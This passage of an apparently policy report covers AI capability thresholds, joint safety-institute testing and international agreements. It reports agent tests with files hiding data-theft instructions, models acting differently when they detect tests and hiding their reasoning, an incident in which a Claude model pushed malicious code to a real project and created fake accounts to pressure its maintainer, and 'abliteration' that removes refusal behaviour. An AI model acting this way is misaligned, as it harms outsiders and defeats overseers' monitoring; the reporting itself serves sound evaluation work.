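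Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's figures, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't include anything a model gains at that stage. Figures from his article, collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show how large these unmeasured gains can be. The capability index combines many tests, and a higher score is better.

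| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicts text better, but it scores 12 points lower. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

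Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. Mowshowitz raised the related problem that labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good and each needs 500 bits to reproduce the same passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, while if the other splits it into 200, it needs 2.5 bits per token and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Measuring per character removes this distortion, but a regulator would still need to specify the test text and keep it out of the training data. Anthropic and OpenAI measured their losses with their own code, so for now outsiders can compare how fast each curve falls but not how high it is.

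The third objection is that if labs could not improve prediction any further, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about half as fast over time as the best models did overall. On that basis, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading labs' private models, and a lab that had reached the limit might put more effort into other ways of improving its models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's models also became far more useful in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though their perplexity barely changed.

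The two companies are closer than this exchange suggests, because Pachocki also wanted other measurements and Kaplan did not reject loss. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That is the better basis for deciding when a developer should stop, since it measures the abilities people are worried about. But a company also has to know in advance whether a law applies to it. A developer can calculate compute before training begins, but can test for capabilities only once a model exists. A low compute threshold is therefore a sensible way to choose which models to examine closely, but a poor guide to which of them are dangerous. The EU's rules already allow for this, because the Commission can designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

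### What one compliance file could cover

A developer could write one risk framework for the EU, California, New York and South Korea. It would use the EU's four risks, which cover most of the catastrophic risks in California's law, and apply to every model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including those used internally. The same test results could support both the European and Californian reports. The framework would need a public and a private version, because the two states require companies to publish their frameworks, while the EU's AI Office receives confidential details.

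The auditor's report under the Accord could also help a company comply with the European code, but only if the auditor tests the model itself. Confirming that the company's controls work as designed would satisfy the Accord's third layer, but the European code requires an independent evaluation of the model's risks.

Incident reports are harder to combine. Suppose a developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that its model has broken into another company's network, and suppose the event counts as an incident everywhere. The Chinese authorities would expect a report by 1 p.m. that day, New York by Thursday morning, the AI Office by Saturday, and California by 16 March. The developer could keep a single log and work to the shortest deadline. But the definitions of an incident differ more than the reporting forms do, so it would still have to decide in each place whether the event counts.

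A developer would need to prepare a separate filing for China. Its content tests cover matters that no other regime here covers, and evidence that a model cannot help to build a weapon would do little to get it approved. A developer also cannot satisfy any of these laws just by showing that it complied with another country's. The AI Office might find a Californian report useful, but it would still have to reach its own conclusion about the model.

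## Do government institutes test AI models in the same way?

A government could more easily rely on another's findings about a model if both had tested it in the same way. Ten AI safety institutes and similar offices have worked towards this since 2024. They now agree on much of what makes a simple automated test sound. But they have not agreed on a common test for dangerous abilities, and no published agreement requires any of them to accept another's results in place of its own.

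### How the institutes formed a network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, several governments and the EU declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists founding members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

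The European AI Office represents the EU, and France also has its own seat. Unlike most members, the AI Office enforces a law and can fine developers. Most other members test a model only if its developer agrees or if anyone can download it.

Two of the leading institutes and the network have since changed their names. In February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation and censorship. CAISI still tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it also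 assesses foreign models and is supposed to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The AI Office enforces the kind of rules that many in Washington consider burdensome, so its job partly conflicts with CAISI's.

The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers said the name reflected the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. They also stressed that wider use of AI depends on public trust. The United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. The name no longer includes "safety", but the narrower purpose helps because the AI Office and CAISI can agree on how to measure a model even if they disagree about regulating it.

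### The pilot: one model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. All three tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on public tests they knew were too easy for it. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, they wanted to learn whether they would get the same results.

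At first, the institutes used different methods. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American institute measured 96.4 percent and Singapore's measured 89.9 percent, although both had given the model the same eight worked examples. The teams shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of picking out the final number. If a model reaches the limit before it states its result, the program marks the answer wrong, even if the reasoning was good. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent, while the British score was 94.8 percent.

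The second test, SQuAD2.0, checks whether a model can answer questions about a text and recognise those that the text doesn't answer. The British score was 73.3, Singapore's 77.5 and the American one 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their instructions, so their score was closer to the best the model could do.

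The participants discussed registering a test plan in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. They also found reporting the range of scores from several prompting methods more informative than choosing one. Disagreements of this size on school maths, where every problem has a single right answer, suggest that institutes could get widely different results when testing whether a model helps with a weapon.

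### The second exercise: ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the next exercise, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, dated 10 February 2025. Nine members, including the EU, contributed to the study of languages described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026).

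The institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, from English and French to Kiswahili and Telugu. The full set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran the tests in every language. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the language then checked them. By the human grades, one model gave an acceptable answer 85.1 percent of the time on average and the other 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English.

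The automatic grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9 percent of the answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. Often in these cases, the model had begun with a warning and then given the harmful information. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The automatic grader accepted the reply because it contained a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it then explained what the test would need.

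The overall rate of disagreement understates how often the grader missed unacceptable answers. Both models answered one set of 400 Japanese prompts, and people judged 111 of the 800 answers unacceptable. The grader had passed 59 of those 111. It failed none of the answers that people judged acceptable, so an institute that relied on it alone would have thought the models much safer than they were.

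Translation also changed what the test measured. In Malay, a prompt about forging someone's handwriting became a much more innocent request to copy it. The Canadian team translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where some of the requests no longer counted as misuse.

Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture, trying several automatic graders, writing clearer rules for borderline answers and running each test more than once. Their own main results came from a single run per language.

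### The third exercise: agents

The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take a series of steps on their own. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the network's largest to date. Nine members took part, not including the United States.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but led the model to a file with hidden instructions to steal data. On average, one model behaved acceptably in 46 percent of cases and the other in 23 percent. Two automatic graders disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

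The pass rates are hard to interpret because they count both harmful behaviour and incompetence as failures. An agent that could not complete a harmless task because it could not use the tool failed, just like one that committed fraud. The Canadian team noticed the opposite effect in Farsi, where agents often started a harmful task but could not finish it, and expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in the language. France's team concluded that testers should report each type of task separately.

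The United Kingdom led the part on cybersecurity. The British, Australian and EU testers gave two downloadable models 119 hacking puzzles in total, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time:

- **Randomness.** When the testers raised the setting that makes answers more varied, one model's average score on the easier set of puzzles fell by about 39 percent. The other model was much less sensitive.
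- **Attempts.** On roughly half of the easier puzzles, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Results became steadier over the first five attempts but hardly improved after that.
- **Budget.** Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes.
- **Tools.** When the testers took away a programming tool, the models mostly found a way round, but on the easier set one used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many.

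Faults in the test also affected the scores. A keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files or unresponsive services in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions misnamed a file, which ruined four of the ten attempts.

Seah and colleagues advised testers to use a quick trial to find each model's best settings, set the budget above the point where more text stops helping, and check that every task is solvable. They warned that the finding on budgets might not apply to stronger models. The British institute has since published evidence that larger budgets raise success rates on cyber tasks.

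### Who designs the tests and who runs them

The members do not all do the same work. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published records of the three exercises and found that the institutes that led them also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no record that Canada or Kenya had run a model in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules.

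The AI Office had the reverse role. It was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes, but Adan and colleagues classify its part as running tests that others had designed. That is useful practice for a new office. But a regulator may one day have to defend a test in court, which will be easier if its own staff chose the tasks and know their weaknesses.

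The records do not show whether members chose these roles or had to accept them. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. They point out that the automatic graders did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and the institute that knew Kiswahili best had little control over the grading. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published exercise after the third.

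### What a shared test has to fix

The network has instead turned its experience into written advice. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. For example, evaluators should state the purpose of a test beforehand, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it, and report how uncertain the result is. NIST, the American standards agency, also announced the list in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, so the United States is still involved in this work despite CAISI's new purpose.

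In July, NAAIMES published a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of models. The guide and the three exercises suggest that two institutes must agree on at least five things before they can compare their results.

| What to fix | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The task, including translations and files | "Forge" becomes "copy", or a file has the wrong name |
| The tools and instructions | One tester helps the model more than another does |
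| The number of attempts and the budget | One tester counts the average result and another the best |
| The grading | An automatic grader accepts harmful answers that begin with a warning |
| The access | The testers use different versions of the model, or only one of them has switched off its safeguards |

A model's score can depend heavily on the tools and instructions it is given. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar, game-like environments, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified the result. With the standard set-up, Astra scored 70.3 percent, below the 79 percent that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored with the same set-up. If a law set a limit at 90 percent, whether Astra exceeded it would depend on which set-up the laboratory used.

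Both figures are legitimate. NAAIMES advises evaluators to grade every model's answers in the same way, but to vary the instructions between models if they want to find out the best each can do. For a safety limit, the higher figure is usually more relevant, because a criminal or a hostile state can adapt the set-up too. The institutes then have to agree on how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance, because one with more staff and computing power will often find abilities that another misses.

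Attempts can produce an even larger gap. Suppose that a model breaks into a simulated network in one attempt out of five, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^k

If a model succeeds at a task in 20 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. One institute could therefore report 20 percent and another 89 percent for the same model, and both would be right. NAAIMES asks evaluators to state how they combined the attempts.

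The guide also warns against using the same questions to improve the instructions and to produce the final score, since the instructions may then work well only on those questions. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen until the final scoring.

Institutes only partly control their access to the models they test. Companies that host the same model may run it in ways that noticeably change its abilities, so NAAIMES wants evaluators to record which host they used. A foreign institute depends on the developer, and sometimes on the developer's government, for access to the strongest models. Blablová, Němečková and colleagues (2026) write in *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* that the US government can cut off access to the most capable American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June 2026.

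The July guide doesn't cover agents, attempts to break through a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, or how to interpret test results. Those subjects matter most for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so the members have so far agreed most fully on the tests that are least informative about severe risks. They announced in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that they plan to turn to agents next.

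Secrecy will make the harder tests difficult to share. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can about their methods but withhold details such as questions about biological weapons, which could help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. That is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests they would most want to check.

### Models that recognise a test

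Even two identical tests may mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The agents in the third exercise occasionally showed signs of this. When the testers asked for a false identity and an application for a social security number, one model complied and described the task as an exercise, adding a warning about responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English across the two models and recommended more realistic tools.

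The UK AI Security Institute encountered a more serious case of the problem in July 2026. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute's researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less often, and they said more often that they were being tested.

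The attack rate may have fallen because the newer models are safer, or because they behave better when they suspect a test. An institute that compared only the rates could not tell which, and might approve a model for the wrong reason.

Testers can check the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers for signs that it suspects a test. NAAIMES recommend reporting any such remarks, but caution that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This check is also becoming weaker. The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling, when asked, what their reasoning shows.

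A more realistic test gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but it can also put outsiders at risk. The July test could affect a real project because the model had internet access. NAAIMES advises evaluators to switch off that access unless the test needs it, which protects outsiders but may also let the model recognise the test. The institutes have not agreed on how to balance realism and safety.

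### Agreements between pairs of countries

Some governments have also made agreements in pairs, which let them share more than they would with the whole network. The United States and the United Kingdom signed the first in April 2024. Later that year, their institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In September 2025, the two countries made a wider technology deal that included staff exchanges and work on measurement and standards. The following month, the United States made similar deals with Japan and South Korea, under which their institutes will also work together on measurement and standards. The United States paused the technology deal with the UK that December because of a trade dispute, but CAISI and the UK institute have since published a joint paper on how to read test records.

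Britain's two most recent agreements are with Canada and Norway, and the Canadian one, dated 13 October 2026, is more specific. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will regularly exchange information on the abilities of frontier models and on evaluation methods. They can send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This partly solves the problem of secrecy, but only for members of that alliance.

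Norway is outside the network, so its agreement with the UK gives it another way to learn from the UK institute's experience. The two countries' ministers signed it in Oslo on 12 November 2026. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the agreement creates no legal obligations.

| | Joint evaluations | Staff exchange | Work on standards |
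|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK, April 2024 | At least one planned | To be explored | Common approach to testing |
| US and UK, September 2025 | Not a specific commitment | Yes | Yes |
| UK and Canada, October 2026 | To be explored | To be explored | Yes |
| UK and Norway, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opportunities to be identified |

The EU has not announced any new agreement resulting from von der Leyen's September 2026 offer to evaluate models with like-minded partners, but it could build on older arrangements. The AI Office and Singapore agreed in November 2024 to cooperate on joint testing, and Blablová and colleagues list digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada that cover AI. The EU's trade and technology council with the United States is no longer active, but in April 2026 the Commission said it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies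 with Washington.

None of these agreements requires a government to accept another's test results. The agreement between Britain and Canada comes closest, because the two governments want standards that lead to "recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". But a government could recognise that a company follows good practices without accepting a foreign test of its model.

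Most member countries have no law requiring a government test before release, so there is no mandatory test that a foreign result could replace. The AI Office, however, may need test results as evidence for an order or a fine. It could treat a British finding as a reason to investigate. If the developer disputed the finding, the AI Office would need to know how the British testers instructed the model, how many attempts they allowed and how they graded the answers. Without those records, it would have to run the test again.

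## What have the international forums agreed, and how do they connect?

The institutes can work out how to test a model, but presidents and ministers decide whether anyone has to act on the result. Since 2023 they have discussed this at a series of summits, in the G7, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, and at smaller meetings of willing countries. Almost everything they have agreed is political, so no court can enforce it. The one treaty among these texts is mainly about human rights and does not cover most of the work inside a frontier lab.

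| Forum | Who takes part | What it produces | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | From 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley to about 90 countries and organisations in New Delhi | Declarations, and company commitments at Seoul | No |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine states and nine or ten companies | Commitments on testing, responsibility and warnings | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process and OECD | The G7, more than 50 supporting countries, and companies that volunteer | A code of conduct and published company reports | No |
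| Council of Europe convention | European and other states, and the EU | A treaty | Yes, for parties that ratify it, once it is in force |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel, all UN members in the Dialogue | Scientific reports and summaries of debates | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Open to all countries, as China proposed it | Cooperation on development, rules and standards | Not specified in the proposal |

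### Four summits, from safety to adoption

The Bletchley Declaration was easy to sign because it did not commit any government to a rule. The decisions leaders took alongside it have lasted longer, in particular commissioning a regular scientific report and creating the first testing institutes.

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 came closest to an agreement on limits. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help people who want chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers intended to work with companies to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not join their statement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made the Seoul commitments, and four more joined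 later. Each was to publish its own safety framework by the next summit.

The governments did not deliver their thresholds at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 governments and organisations, including China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered access, competition, jobs and energy use as well as safety, but contained no threshold. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Several companies had also not published their frameworks by then, and the Seoul commitments include no penalty for being late.

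The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had the most signatories but the least content on limits. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists China, Russia and the EU among the signatories, along with the United States and the United Kingdom, which rejoined after not signing in Paris.

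The New Delhi text has seven pillars, which the Indian hosts called "chakras". Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists among them wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, social empowerment, training, and secure and trusted systems. Even the passage on security presents it as a foundation for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". Leaders at Bletchley had treated safety as a reason for caution, but in New Delhi it had become a way to increase the use of AI. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the change as a move away from "theoretical hazards". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) was more critical, describing a week that was strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments.

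Over the four summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled while the content on severe risks shrank. That fits Fort's expectation that a forum open to the whole world will settle for subjects that require few members to give anything up. But the hosts' aims also mattered. France wanted to attract investors, and India wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI, a legitimate subject for a summit even if it does little for model testing. Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

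### A call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders published a short joint statement citing cases in which AI systems had got around the safeguards of their tests and broken into real computers. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and the first signatures.

The leaders demanded that companies adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to judge the risks. They demanded that governments and regional organisations develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expert help. They also demanded that UN members explore creating an international body that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when a model crosses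 a capability threshold.

The last demand goes well beyond anything von der Leyen proposed at Bletchley. An institution also cannot convene states over a threshold until somebody sets one, which nobody has done. The verb "explore" lets a government support the idea without supporting any particular design.

Von der Leyen signed as President of the Commission, five days after she offered in a speech to work on evaluation with like-minded partners. Her signature shows that she had not given up on worldwide standards. She seems to be pursuing both practical testing with a few partners and a common institution through the UN, but she has not explained how the first would lead to the second.

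The leaders left the call open for others to join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September. Three days later there were 26 countries, not including the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) gives a figure of about 30 by 2 November, assuming it describes the same call, as seems likely.

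### The Paris Declaration: who signed

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, many of them by video. The French and Canadian governments call the result the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, while the Government of the Netherlands calls it the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

The lists of signatories also differ. The first one, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, from the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies are on both:

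- Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States;
- Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which have French roots;
- Cohere from Canada;
- Black Forest Labs from Germany;
- Domyn from Italy;
- Synthesia from the United Kingdom.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is only on the Canadian list, and neither government explains why. Four research and policy groups also supported the text, including LawZero, the safety organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

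Neither the EU nor China signed, although three EU member states did. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Google and Meta did not sign either. Of the six companies that had signed the White House Accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed in Paris. The United Kingdom signed, although it had refused to sign the statement at the Paris summit 21 months earlier.

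### The Paris Declaration: clause by clause

The signatories agree that the risks of frontier models are global and that no state, company or international organisation can manage them alone. They also agree that predictable rules and rigorous evaluation standards are needed, and that early results are urgent. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the urgent subjects. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification, but the Declaration gives no detail beyond that word, so it is not clear who would verify what.

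Three commitments follow.

The common framework for evaluation and risk management is to build on existing frameworks and concentrate on loss of control and misuse, especially misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Common technical standards, tools and methods would support it. The signatories see a role for NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, in making methods and results easier to compare. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

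If the British institute and OpenAI both tested a model for hacking ability, a reader could use the repository's common format to see how many attempts each had allowed and who graded the answers, the details that made the institutes' early results hard to compare. But each signatory decides which of its findings are sensitive, and it will probably withhold most of those on weapons.

**Responsibility and accountability.** The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities and with credible outside evaluation. This is the strongest wording in the text, but its effect depends on the country, and strict compliance with nine sets of national rules would fall far short of a common standard. A French authority can rely on the AI Act, while a British one has no binding standard for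 frontier models to enforce. The clause also does not settle whose standards an American company must follow when it sells a model in all nine countries.

Governments recognise that their laws should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage in another country, but they do not promise to change those laws.

Developers make more specific promises. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting testing by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. Under these conditions, a developer that turned an evaluator away could probably still claim to have kept its word.

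The Declaration's most concrete promise is to have fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than European law, because the AI Act mostly does not cover those stages. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies that others have downloaded, and several signatories release downloadable models. The Declaration also doesn't specify when a developer should shut a model down, and without an agreed limit, each company decides for itself.

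Developers acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", a technique that finds and removes the pattern of activity inside a model that makes it refuse harmful requests. A person with a downloaded model can do this without retraining it from scratch. The signatories want to address the danger while keeping the benefits of open models, but do not propose how to do both. Developers also recognise that good internal governance needs continuous risk management, adversarial testing and reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

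**Information sharing and early warning.** The signatories call rapid alert systems essential. They recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently and of sharing news of serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other early signs of harm. This information could pass between companies, between governments, or between a company and a government. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" to organise this work. Governments do commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels.

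### What anyone could check

Outsiders could test four of these promises against evidence.

| Promise | Who made it | Evidence that they had kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, in a shared repository | All signatories | The repository exists and the results in it are comparable |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | A document for each model, although readers cannot see what it leaves out |
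| Be able to shut a model down, even in training | Developers | A demonstration to an outside inspector |
| Give whistleblowers a secure channel | Governments | A working channel in each of the nine countries |

None of the four has a deadline. The signatories also have not said who will write the common framework, the standards behind it or the cooperation mechanism, so these three are statements of intent.

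CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, complained that the Declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Both points are correct. Ministers in Seoul had planned to work on thresholds, but the signatories in Paris did not repeat the plan. A defender could answer that rival companies and nine governments were never going to agree on limits at a single meeting, and that the Declaration gives campaigners a text to hold companies to. Breaking a promise can also have legal consequences. American consumer law, for example, forbids companies to deceive the public about what they do. Such laws would help most with the promises on disclosure and shutdown, which are worded firmly enough for someone to show a breach.

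### The four pillars, three years later

The Declaration, which the EU did not sign, includes much of von der Leyen's Bletchley framework. Her testing pillar is reflected most fully. She wanted internationally accepted procedures and standards, and the signatories have promised a common framework that such standards would support.

Her third and fourth pillars, incident reports and alerts, are weaker in the Declaration. She had asked for a standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident, but the signatories recognise the value of a common classification, which is only the first step towards a procedure. She had also asked for an international alert system. The signatories agree that such systems are essential but have not decided whether to set up a mechanism to run one. This is disappointing, because the incidents of 2026 were the main reason for the meeting.

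Her first pillar was a scientific community with public money and access to supercomputers. The Declaration includes independent evaluators and expresses the hope that more countries will be able to use their methods, but it provides no money or computers. It also covers shutdown mechanisms, whistleblowers and liability for cross-border harm, which she did not mention at Bletchley. These additions deal with what happens inside a company, and they reflect three years in which most of the alarming news came from the labs.

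### What companies tell the OECD

Japan started the G7's Hiroshima process during its 2023 presidency, a few months before the summits began. It is the only one of the forums to have produced a set of company reports in a common format. On 30 October 2023, three days before von der Leyen spoke at Bletchley, the G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models before and after release, publishing reports on what they can and cannot do, protecting them against theft, and labelling AI-generated content where possible. The tenth action is to help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate.

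In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does research for its members, launched a reporting scheme for the code. A company fills in a questionnaire in seven parts, which cover:

1. how it identifies and evaluates risks;
2. how it manages them and keeps its systems secure;
3. what it publishes about its models;
4. how it governs itself and handles incidents;
5. how it marks AI-generated content;
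6. what safety research it pays for;
7. how its work serves wider human interests.

The OECD puts the answers online, and companies are supposed to update them every year. In September 2025 it reviewed the first round of 20 reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese groups such as NTT and KDDI had submitted reports, but Meta had not. The OECD found that companies commonly combined technical tests with internal reviews, and that many also used outside testers. Large technology companies generally had more developed practices. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still immature, and mostly the largest companies had them.

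These reports are good evidence of what companies consider normal but weaker evidence of safety, because the companies write their own answers and the OECD does not audit them. The questions are also about procedures, so two developers could both report adversarial testing even if one spent an afternoon on it and the other three months. A standard could fix this by specifying what counts as a test, but the code leaves that to the standards bodies.

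The scheme's membership is its main political advantage. The United States belongs to the G7, the EU attends its meetings, and more than 50 countries, though not China, have joined a group that supports the process. The G7 leaders discussed AI again at Evian on 17 June 2026, where technology executives joined them. ABC News headlined its report *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The Paris signatories cite the Hiroshima process and the Evian meeting as groundwork for their text.

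### The only treaty

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 members, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and Norway were among the ten that signed on the first day. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025.

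Signing the convention only signals that a state intends to join it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

States that ratify must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights and democratic processes. They must have a way to assess and reduce risks, offer people a remedy when AI violates their rights, and set up effective oversight. They must also consider whether to ban some uses or place a moratorium on them.

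The exemptions are large:

- **National defence** is outside the treaty altogether.
- **National security** activities are exempt if a state chooses, although they must still respect international law.
- **Research and development** is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Private companies** are covered automatically only when they act for a public authority. For the rest, each state may apply the treaty's duties or take "other appropriate measures".

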